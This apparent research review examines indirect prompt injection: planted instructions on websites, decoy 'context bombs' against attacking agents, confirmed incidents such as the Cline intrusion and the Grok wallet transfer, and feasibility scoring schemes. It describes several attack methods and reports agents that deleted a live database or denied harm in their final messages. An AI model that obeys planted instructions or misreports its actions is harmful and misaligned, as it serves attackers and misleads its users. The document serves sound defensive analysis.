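Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions openly try to replace the model's task, and conclude that attackers rely on direct orders rather than subtle persuasion. That result was almost inevitable, because they searched for phrases that override instructions. The search would have missed the false refund claim that Zhang and colleagues tested, in which a buyer misstates an amount, because it contains no such phrase. The method may also partly explain the heavy reuse of templates, since a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

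The search would also miss many instructions in other languages, in disguised spelling or in pictures. Common Crawl under-represents pages behind a login, and it can't capture content that a site shows only to AI agents. The researchers rightly call their count a lower bound on explicit text instructions, and how far the true number exceeds it is unknown.

### Why other reports sound more alarming

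Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to keep out, and a smaller malicious category that included instructions to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

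Google gives no absolute counts, so the 32% could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. It describes the malicious instructions as unsophisticated and says most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It did not find significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. One page had instructions meant to waste an AI reader's time by sending it to another page that never finishes loading.

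The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani writes that attackers have found a way to "weaponize" AI agents. Forcepoint elsewhere calls the ten examples "working attacks". Somebody had planted the text on real websites, but its presence there doesn't show that the attacks worked. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one of them contained complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thinks that templates shared between sites point to organised tools.

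*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes the threat in more alarming terms than the other reports. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, and concludes that attackers are "actively" using the technique as a weapon. It presents 12 short cases and a longer one about a scam advert with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attempt working on a real ad-checking system.

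Unit 42 grades the severity of a planted instruction by its intended effect, because it can seldom tell whether an attack succeeded. A hidden line on a hobby site that tells agents to delete their database therefore counts as "critical", the top grade, even if no agent has ever obeyed it. Google found similar instructions, classified them as malicious, and judged them unlikely to work.

| Source | How it found the instructions | What it measured | Commercial interest |
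|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Phrase search of 1.2 billion addresses, plus two other search engines | Counts, purposes and compliance | None evident |
| Google | Phrase search of Common Crawl, sorted by a model and by people | Change over time, without totals | Sells AI that reads web pages |
| Forcepoint | Hunting for threats on live websites | Ten examples | Sells security products |
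| Unit 42 | Records from its own monitoring | 12 cases, and percentages without a total | Sells security products |

These sources differ in tone, but all of them found real instructions, many of them crude. The two security companies looked for threats and show the worst they found, whereas Khodayari and colleagues counted everything that matched their search phrases, including copyright notices. One planted instruction, to repeat the same word millions of times, seems to be in both Unit 42's collection and that of Khodayari and colleagues, who list it as offensive disruption. Unit 42 gives it its lowest grade.

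Selection also affects the percentages. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the purposes in Unit 42's records, while instructions to run any command make up about 1% of the instances in the academic study. Unit 42 classes 37.8% of its planted text as visible, far more than Khodayari and colleagues do. Their study includes thousands of headers, which visitors don't see, and counts text outside the visible part of the page as hidden. That may include footers, where Unit 42 found two of its visible examples.

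The companies' commercial interests are a reason to give less weight to how they describe the threat, but their examples are specific enough for other people to check. Khodayari and colleagues are the best guide to how common planted instructions are, because only they publish both a count and the number of pages they searched. Google's scan is the only one of the four that measures a trend, but it covers three months, which is a short time from which to predict the next year.

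### Planted instructions as a defence

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. AI agents don't consistently follow it, so some owners now write instructions directly to the model. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, most of the instructions for detecting bots were small tests. For example, an employer might hide a line in a job advert that asks any AI writing an application to include a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in an application, the employer knows that a model read the advert.

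An employer can infer very little from an application without the phrase. If models follow such an instruction one time in a hundred, the trap misses 99 of every 100 automated applications. It can also catch a person who wrote most of the letter and asked a chatbot to polish it.

A more ambitious use of planted text is to defend a company's network against hackers' AI agents, which have to read whatever they find there. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes hiding valuable machines behind misleading information, setting out bait that exposes the agents, and trapping them in loops.

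Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has tested several versions of planted instructions. In July 2026 it planted short texts meant to trigger a model's own safety training, so that an attacking agent would refuse to continue. Tracebit reports that over 152 runs with five models, the share of attacks that gained administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. Criminals used planted instructions before Tracebit did. In 2025 the security company Check Point described malware that carried an instruction for any AI tool inspecting it.

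The larger test, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), came in October. Seven models attacked a practice network in Amazon's cloud over 773 runs. Each agent started with a low-level account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data. Tracebit tried nine kinds of decoy, separately and together, including a fake security report that labelled the real targets as traps and a set of encrypted files that took considerable effort to crack.

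Most of these decoys mislead the agent with false information, as the buyer with the inflated refund does, and few depend on giving it an order.

| Models | Runs that reached an objective, without the nine decoys | With all nine decoys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Astra, GLM and Opus | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |
| All seven | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

The fake report alone produced most of this effect against the first four models, cutting their successful runs from 39 to two. Some agents treated it as true and stopped early, although real weaknesses remained open. Across the six models with complete records, the average computing cost per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

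Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that context bombs cut attack success by up to 91%. This figure refers to the average number of objectives reached per run, which fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 99% to 19%, and this measure is more relevant to a company that wants to keep intruders out altogether.

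OpenAI's Astra did much better than the rest, still reaching an objective in eight out of ten runs, though it took 81 minutes per run instead of nine. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reports that Astra reached its objectives sooner when the fake report was there. A report that names the real targets, even as traps, may help an attacker who doesn't believe it. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive, and that some attackers have enough time and money to run many attempts in parallel.

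All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests by a seller of decoys, with about ten runs for each model and set-up. The effect on the weaker models is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear how well the decoys would work against an attacker who expects them, or how they would affect a company's own AI agents, which might read the same fake report and treat it as real.

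Expecting decoys may make an AI attacker less effective. ai.rud.is (2026) describes an earlier Tracebit experiment in which simply telling the attacking models that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Another study found otherwise, but it asked each model for a single judgement, without the tools and memory a real attacking agent would have. If the effect holds up, a company could get some of the protection of decoys just by announcing them, at least until attackers learned which announcements to ignore.

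## Which prompt injections have caused confirmed harm?

Very few prompt injections have caused confirmed harm, going by the public record. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent caused harm or served an attacker. They kept 199 incidents that they could verify and in which the agent's own action did the damage. In 72 of these, the harm happened outside any test. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and 76 of those were prompt injections.

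Most of the real damage came from agents that made mistakes without being attacked. One sent away $441,000 worth of cryptocurrency after getting the unit wrong, and another, made by the software company Replit, deleted a customer's live database.

Language models assigned the causes. When one of the models labelled the 72 cases again, six of its labels differed from the first ones on whether there was an attacker. The true number of injections could be slightly higher than two, but labelling errors wouldn't bring it close to the number of demonstrations.

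### Flaws with no known exploitation

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known demonstration. In 2025 researchers showed that an email could make the assistant leak a company's private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no exploitation by attackers, according to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). The title of a 2025 paper by Reddy and Gujral calls EchoLeak the "first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit", but "real-world" refers to the product, since only researchers are known to have attacked it.

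A flaw in Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, became public in August 2026. The security company Mindgard found that files in a malicious project could make the agent send sensitive data from the user's computer to an outsider. The user had to open the project in a particular way and then send the agent any message. Amazon said it had fixed the problem in January, seven months before The Hacker News published *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). Neither company reported a victim.

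Researchers often find such flaws. Willison (2025) describes in *The Summer of Johann* how Johann Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025, covering ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and seven other tools by the middle of the month. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a workplace agent that leaked data even where the organisation had restricted its web searches. These reports show that the weakness is widespread, but they are not evidence that criminals were using the flaws.

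Published exploits can also stop working on newer models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 of them, including EchoLeak, in simulated products and ran them on five recent models. The agents did harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The team later adjusted eight of the exploits and ran them again, and five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. EchoLeak did not work on any model they tried, but a simulation can't fully reproduce Copilot's internals. The result therefore doesn't refute the original finding, which Microsoft acknowledged by fixing the flaw.

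### Attempts by real actors

Some attackers plant text to interfere with defenders. The security company ESET found that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had added a comment about building a nuclear weapon to malicious code it used against a target in Ukraine. The comment doesn't affect how the code runs. According to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), the group wanted any AI tool inspecting the code to refuse to read the rest. Tracebit's decoys use the same kind of refusal to stop attackers.

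Criminals had already tried this in June 2026 in a series of Python packages (ready-made code that programmers download). Another security company, Socket, thought the trick could work on badly designed scanners that feed a file straight to a model. Both companies explained the text's purpose, but neither named a scanner that the text had stopped.

Other criminals are selling injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in summer 2026, describes adverts on closed forums for software that hides instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. An invitation can enter the victim's calendar automatically, so an assistant might read it before the victim does. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would act on the text in one of the PDFs, and the adverts don't show that the tools work.

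Proofpoint sells email security and has a reason to play up prompt injection, but it acknowledges that most reporting on the threat still comes from research and speculation. It suspects that criminals haven't switched to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works so well.

Researchers have also tried to influence AI reviewers of their own papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions, mostly telling an AI reviewer to be positive. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Khodayari and colleagues found that some job candidates do something similar. To confirm harm, someone would have to show that the hidden text changed a model's verdict and that an editor or employer relied on that verdict, but the person who lost out would probably never know.

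The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud is unusual because it admitted planting instructions. In the week of 30 November 2026, a developer noticed that ordinary requests through its official command-line tool were returning text that instructed his AI agent to send back details such as the computer's login name, its internet address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The company said that this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts.

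The developer sent nothing, and The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no evidence that any other agent had complied. Alibaba has not disclosed whether it received any data. It blamed the injected text on a high rate of requests, but hasn't explained why the developer later got the same text in reply to a single request.

The attempt that came closest to serious damage was in July 2025, when an intruder added code to an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI programming assistant. The code contained a prompt that would have made the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the code from working and that no customer lost anything. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning. The intruder had changed the product using an access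 token with too many privileges, so the malicious prompt was the payload and played no part in the break-in.

### Three incidents with losses

| Incident | Who was affected | Who confirmed it | What they lost | Part played by the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Developers who installed them | The project's maintainers | More than 2,000 passwords, keys and tokens | Helped search computers that the attacker already controlled |
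| Cline, February 2026 | Users behind about 4,000 downloads | The company | Control over what was on their computers | Probably the way in |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | The wallet, and possibly other holders of the token | The founder of the wallet service | $150,000–200,000 in tokens, most of it since returned | Triggered the transfer |

Attackers compromised Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software, through a conventional command injection, in which a program runs text that it should only have stored or displayed. They published versions of Nx containing malware that looked for AI assistants installed on each computer and prompted them to search for valuable files. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets.

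The harm was serious, but the incident is a poor example of harm caused by prompt injection. The malware was already running with the victim's privileges and collected many of the secrets itself, so the assistants were helpful but not essential.

The Python packages of June 2026 raise a similar difficulty. Even if their malware stole something, the text about weapons contributed to the theft only if it kept a scanner from catching them. Australian police have arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to earlier attacks in the same series. But the source code had leaked in May, so somebody else may have made the June packages.

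### How an intruder got into Cline

Cline is an open-source AI programming assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent running on Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on the project's page. They also let the agent run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could use a report's title to take control of the agent and then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

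Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times without getting a proper answer. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within about half an hour.

By then someone else had probably gained access. Khan tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to his statement in the AI Incident Database, but the copy was public for a time. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted problem report from 28 January whose title closely matched Khan's tests. Khan noticed signs of tampering in Cline's release system a few days after 28 January.

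On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. He warned Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers.

The planted text was probably the intruder's first step, but Khan cautioned that he couldn't tell how the intruder first got in, and Bargury couldn't recover the deleted files that the planted text led to. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could have used the flaw to reach the credentials, but not what this intruder did.

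Ordinary security failures made the rest of the attack possible. Cline let an agent run commands even though it read text from strangers, and the agent shared storage with the system that published releases. The company left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days. On 9 February it deleted the wrong credential, then checked its work on a management page that didn't show the one still in use. If it had deleted the right one, the intruder could not have used it to publish anything on 17 February, even though the injection had already worked.

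The bad version was available for about eight hours. The figure in the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is based on estimated downloads, and one machine can download a package more than once. Cline rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the intruder took no user data. Still, users got an agent they hadn't asked for, with wide access to their computers. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter proving a point, but a criminal with the same credential could have published malware.

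### How Grok's wallet lost its money

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, posts publicly on the social network X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. On 4 May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code that led Grok to pass an instruction to Bankr's bot. The bot then transferred 3 billion tokens, which the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000.

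Bankr's founder confirmed the loss. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, about 80% of the money has been returned and the remaining 20% is in dispute, so the lasting loss is at most $30,000 to $40,000. Transfers of this kind appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can check for themselves that the tokens moved. The AI Incident Database also lists other holders of the token among those allegedly harmed.

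The injected text mattered more here than in the other two incidents, because the bot would not have sent the money without it. But the main weakness was how Bankr granted authority. Nobody at xAI managed the wallet, and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money in it. That rule is reasonable for a person's account but bad for a chatbot that replies to strangers in public. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* adds that a digital membership pass in the wallet had given it broader power to make transfers.

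Bankr's bot was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, because it treated the stranger's instructions in Grok's reply as the owner's. A spending limit or a human approval step would probably have prevented the loss, whether or not Grok detected the instructions in the text it repeated.

### Official lists of exploited vulnerabilities

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known official list of software flaws that attackers have used. It adds flaws "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2026), and US federal agencies must fix them by a deadline.

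Several 2026 entries in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities involve AI products. thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* describes an ordinary SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models. A second LiteLLM flaw let logged-in users run commands on the host computer, according to Particle.news' *CISA Adds LiteLLM Command‑Injection Flaw to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities List*. Callahan (2026), in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, counted three AI-related flaws among the seven that CISA added on 2 September.

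None of the AI entries in these notices and reports is a prompt injection. Attackers are exploiting the ordinary software around the models. VulnCheck, a private company with a broader list of exploited flaws, added 495 in the first half of 2026. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also names AI gateways such as LiteLLM and tools for building models among the new targets.

But a prompt injection could cause real harm and still not qualify for CISA's list. CISA requires a flaw to have a CVE number (a standard label for a publicly known vulnerability) and a clear remedy that users can apply. Mindgard's Kiro flaw has no CVE number. The theft from Grok's wallet depended on how two online services worked together, so their customers had nothing to update. If the NCSC is right that no product can entirely remove the risk of prompt injection, there will often be no clear remedy.

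A CVE number is a common name for a flaw. An organisation can assign one as soon as somebody shows that the flaw exists, so the number isn't evidence of exploitation either. EchoLeak has one, although Microsoft knows of no attack. The sabotaged release of Amazon Q, whose code didn't work, also has one, as does another Kiro flaw, which Amazon fixed in June 2026.

Few numbered vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with the help of AI, VulnCheck confirmed that about 14 (1.3%) had been exploited. Expel, a security company that monitors 50 suppliers of AI tools, also found that attackers had exploited only a small percentage of the numbered vulnerabilities in those tools. Expel counts published demonstrations as signs of exploitation, so the share that criminals have used may be even smaller.

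### What missing logs can hide

The intrusion at Cline and the theft that emptied Grok's wallet both left public traces, the first in a software registry and the second on a blockchain. Most of the injections that researchers demonstrate would be harder to notice. Of the 76 in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, 44 disclosed data, and copying data leaves the original in place. In some products, an injection can send the data out in a request to load an image, which looks like normal traffic.

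The agent may not report the harm it did. In the replications, its final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Attackers can also remove evidence. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint found contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the prompt afterward. In the Cline case, the planted problem report survived only because an independent archive had copied it.

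To find a successful injection, an investigator needs a record of what the model read, what the user asked for, every action the agent took and where any data went. Published reports rarely include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the text the agent read just before the harmful step. Often only the company that runs the service could have kept these records. Outsiders therefore can't check Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak, or find out what Alibaba received.

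The amount of harm that could be hidden is limited. Thieves often reveal a theft when they demand a ransom or sell the data, and Proofpoint found criminals still testing their injection tools in 2026. The public record is fairly good evidence that prompt injection has rarely led to large thefts of money or to sabotage, since the victims would notice. It is much weaker evidence about data copied without the owner's knowledge.

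## How is the feasibility of an attack scored?

Security assessors scored the difficulty of attacks long before language models existed, and some now apply the same methods to AI. One of the main methods, attack potential, comes from Common Criteria (2022), the international rules for testing the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 18045 has the same content, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). An assessor gives an attack points on five factors and adds them up, and a higher total means a harder attack.

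| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
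| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several custom-made kinds |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs. An assessor can mark it "none", which rules out the attack regardless of the other scores. A total of 0–9 means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed. The next levels are enhanced-basic (10–13), moderate (14–19), high (20–24) and beyond high (25 or more).

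One factor can often replace another, since an expert may need less time and a good tool may replace an expert. Under Common Criteria, assessors should score the combination with the lowest total.

When an attack depends on luck, the score can include the average time it takes to succeed. A worked example in Common Criteria describes a terminal where an attacker can guess another user's PIN up to 60 times an hour. There are 5,026 permitted four-digit PINs, so the attacker needs about 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours at the maximum rate. An assessor can look up that time in the table like any other.

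### From feasibility to risk

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021), rates how feasible an attack is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the rating falls as the required effort rises, from high feasibility for low effort to very low feasibility for very high effort. Assessors can get the rating from attack potential, from part of the CVSS system described below, or simply from how close the attacker must get to the vehicle.

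They rate impact separately, from negligible to severe, for safety, money, operation and privacy. Synopsys, a company that sells software-testing tools, stresses that this means impact on the road user, not the manufacturer. Feasibility and impact together give the risk, usually through a grid with one on each axis.

A feasibility rating measures how much effort an attack would take, not how likely somebody is to attempt it, so an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out still gets a high rating. itemis' *Attack Feasibility* bases this approach on the idea that attackers choose the path of least effort rather than acting at random. Common Criteria also considers motivation, but according to Common Criteria, motivation is hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes.

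### Attacks through calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the automotive method to Google's Gemini assistants. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared files. When the user later asked about upcoming meetings, for example, the assistant read the planted text and acted on it. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a deployed product, but only against their own accounts.

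One study scored each of 14 attacks from 0 to 3 on six factors, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Five of the factors were standard, and the sixth was how much the user has to do for the attack to work. The average score determined the feasibility level, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". For impact, the study used the worst rating across four categories, so an attack that was critical for privacy and negligible in the other three counted as critical.

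| Risk | Attacks | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows at home, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, an email attack that spreads itself | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Very low |
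| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

The paper rates 73% of the attacks as high risk or above, but its own list shows ten of 14, or 71%. It takes the disinformation attack from someone else's earlier work and argues for the self-spreading attack as an extension of the email theft.

Almost all the attacks have the same likelihood scores. According to the paper, the attacker needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day (3), can strike at any time (3), and relies on something the user does often (2). The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". If one score were a point lower, the four critical risks would become very high, but the same ten attacks would still rate high or above, so the main finding would hold.

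The lower ratings in the last column are less certain. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker facing five defences together would need a cluster of graphics processors, advanced AI skills, inside knowledge and several months. That gives an average of 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point would raise all six medium risks to high. The team estimated these scores without attacking a defended assistant. They may have overestimated what an attacker needs, since the automated attacks on email assistants in the third section needed only a commercial model that rewrote its own failed attempts.

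Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had filmed them working on its products. It also said it had responded by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and improving its detection of injected text.

The study's word "likelihood" is misleading, because all six factors measure how easy an attack is, and none measures how many people want to carry it out. "Very likely" here means "easy for anyone who tries", which is compatible with the small number of confirmed injections in the previous section.

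### A road sign and an email

Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign, too subtly for people to notice, to make a particular model of car miss it. A second attacker sends an email containing a planted instruction to the marketplace's assistant from the first section. An assessor might score these two attacks as follows, with a third attack, covering the sign with a bag, for comparison.

| Factor | Subtly altered sign | Planted email | Bag over the sign |
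|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 (up to two months) | 1 (a few days, with rehearsal) | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public stand-in models) | 0 (public address) | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (brief access to the sign) | 0 (anyone can send an email) | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 (a test car and computing power) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18, moderate | 4, basic | 1, basic |

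The sign's score assumes that a transfer attack will work, but published designs mostly failed on the commercial cars described in the sixth section. If the attacker needed the manufacturer's confidential model, the knowledge score would rise from 0 to 7 and the total to 25, which is rated "beyond high". If the goal is a car that doesn't stop, the assessor should score the easiest route, which is the bag.

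The email's rating depends on which goal the assessor scores. If the attacker wants the assistant to write a misleading draft, the total is 4 whatever tools the assistant has. If the attacker wants money and the assistant can only write drafts, the email alone can't get it, and the assessor might mark the window as "none". Once the shop lets the assistant issue refunds, stealing money also becomes a 4-point attack, even though the attacker's email, skills and equipment haven't changed.

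Permission to act also raises the impact. On Nassi and colleagues' scale, a loss under $100 is minor and one between $1,000 and $10,000 is severe. A "very likely" attack is a medium risk if the loss is minor and a very high risk if it is severe. A firm limit on total refunds can therefore lower the risk even if the injection is just as easy.

### CVSS and flaws that only sometimes work

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate the severity of software flaws, on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US-based non-profit that owns the system, defines version 4.0 in its official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The base score depends on how an attacker would exploit the flaw and what damage would follow. Sophos lists the five questions about exploitation: whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special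 conditions, what privileges the attacker must have, and what a user must do.

Base scores are supposed to stay the same over time and for every user. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes them as the worst-case severity, without regard to any particular system. This makes sense for a missing password check in one version of a program, because the same input will work every time on anyone's computer.

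A planted instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. CVSS can account for uncertain success in some attacks. For example, CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* describes a flaw that an attacker can exploit only during a short time window, and its score reflects this dependence on conditions beyond the attacker's control. But CVSS rates attack complexity only as low or high, so it has no natural way to record the variation in the third section's role-confusion experiment, where planted commands succeeded between 2% and 70% of the time depending on their style.

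The result can also change if a company updates its model or gives the assistant new tools. FIRST strongly recommends that users adjust a CVSS score for their own circumstances and for evidence of exploitation. These adjustments can help account for new tools, but they don't provide a success rate.

Attack potential works somewhat better here, because an assessor can convert a success rate into time, as in the PIN example. If an email succeeds with one recipient in 50, the attacker needs to email 50 recipients on average, which adds almost no effort. The conversion is valid only if the assessor knows the rate and a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

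### Scores designed for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing a CVSS-based score for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. An assessor starts with the CVSS score and rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten characteristics, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and how unpredictable it is. The final score is

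AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

C is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 without effective defences and 0.67 with strong ones. The middle term adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so a more powerful agent gets a higher score for the same flaw.

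A flaw with a CVSS score of 5 and a published demonstration would score 6.0, or medium, in an assistant that only drafts replies, where the ten ratings might add up to 2. The same flaw would score 7.4, or high, in an assistant that issues refunds by itself, where the ratings might add up to 5. OWASP advises restricting the agent's powers when they account for most of the score, because fixing the original flaw alone won't help much.

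One weakness of the formula for prompt injection is that unpredictability can only raise the score. OWASP recognises that some flaws work only part of the time and that assessors need to think in terms of probability, yet an agent that obeys a planted instruction one time in 50 can score higher than an otherwise identical agent that obeys it every time. Unpredictable agents are harder to test and control, which is a reason to worry about them, but that is separate from the attacker's chance of success.

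The other weakness is that the difference between 0.97 and 1 can change the score by at most 0.3 points, so a flaw that only researchers have exploited scores almost the same as one that criminals are using. OWASP argues that attackers can immediately reuse a demonstration written in ordinary language, and that AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. Both are good reasons to expect quick reuse, but as the previous section described, researchers have demonstrated far more injections than are known to have caused harm.

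OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional. It also warns users not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. The rankings used to calculate the scores have the same problem. Nassi and colleagues average six of them and OWASP's formula adds up ten, and both methods treat every step as the same size.

### How MITRE ATLAS marks real use

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the source of several fraud cases in the fifth section. It records the evidence for a technique separately from any severity score. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of "technique maturity", which MITRE introduced in September 2025:

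- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Cunningham (2026) describes a filter that lets users of the catalogue sort techniques by these levels.

These levels are close to the four grades of evidence in the first section, except that "realized" covers both attempts and confirmed harm. Each level applies to a whole technique, so one theft by prompt injection is enough to mark that kind of injection as realized, even if most variants have worked only in tests. A realized technique isn't necessarily easy to use, since a well-funded state might be the only attacker able to use it.

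### Why two assessors can disagree

Assessors can follow the same method and still get different totals. In the PIN example, Common Criteria assumes "easy" access to the terminal and gives a total of 1 point. But its table assigns 1 point for the time and 1 for easy access, which makes 2. It also defines easy access as less than a day, so 42 hours should count as "moderate", which brings the total to 5. All three totals fall in the lowest level, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the result here, but it would if the totals fell on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points.

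The car industry has a similar problem. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434, point out that the standard recommends methods but doesn't specify exactly how to determine feasibility. In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) question whether methods from ordinary IT suit vehicles.

People also change the definitions when they adapt a scoring method. In Common Criteria, "restricted" knowledge means information that a developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Nassi and colleagues use the term for the victim's email address, which many people give out freely. They also describe the impact of disinformation as minor, which would make it a medium risk on their grid, but they list the risk as low.

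A new version of a scoring method can also change the scores. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains in *CVSS V4.0* that this version dropped two of the older measures to lower scores, because many base scores had been too high. OWASP tells assessors not to use CVSS 3.1 scores in its formula, because they aren't directly comparable with 4.0 scores. Common Criteria cautions that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

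### How quickly scores go out of date

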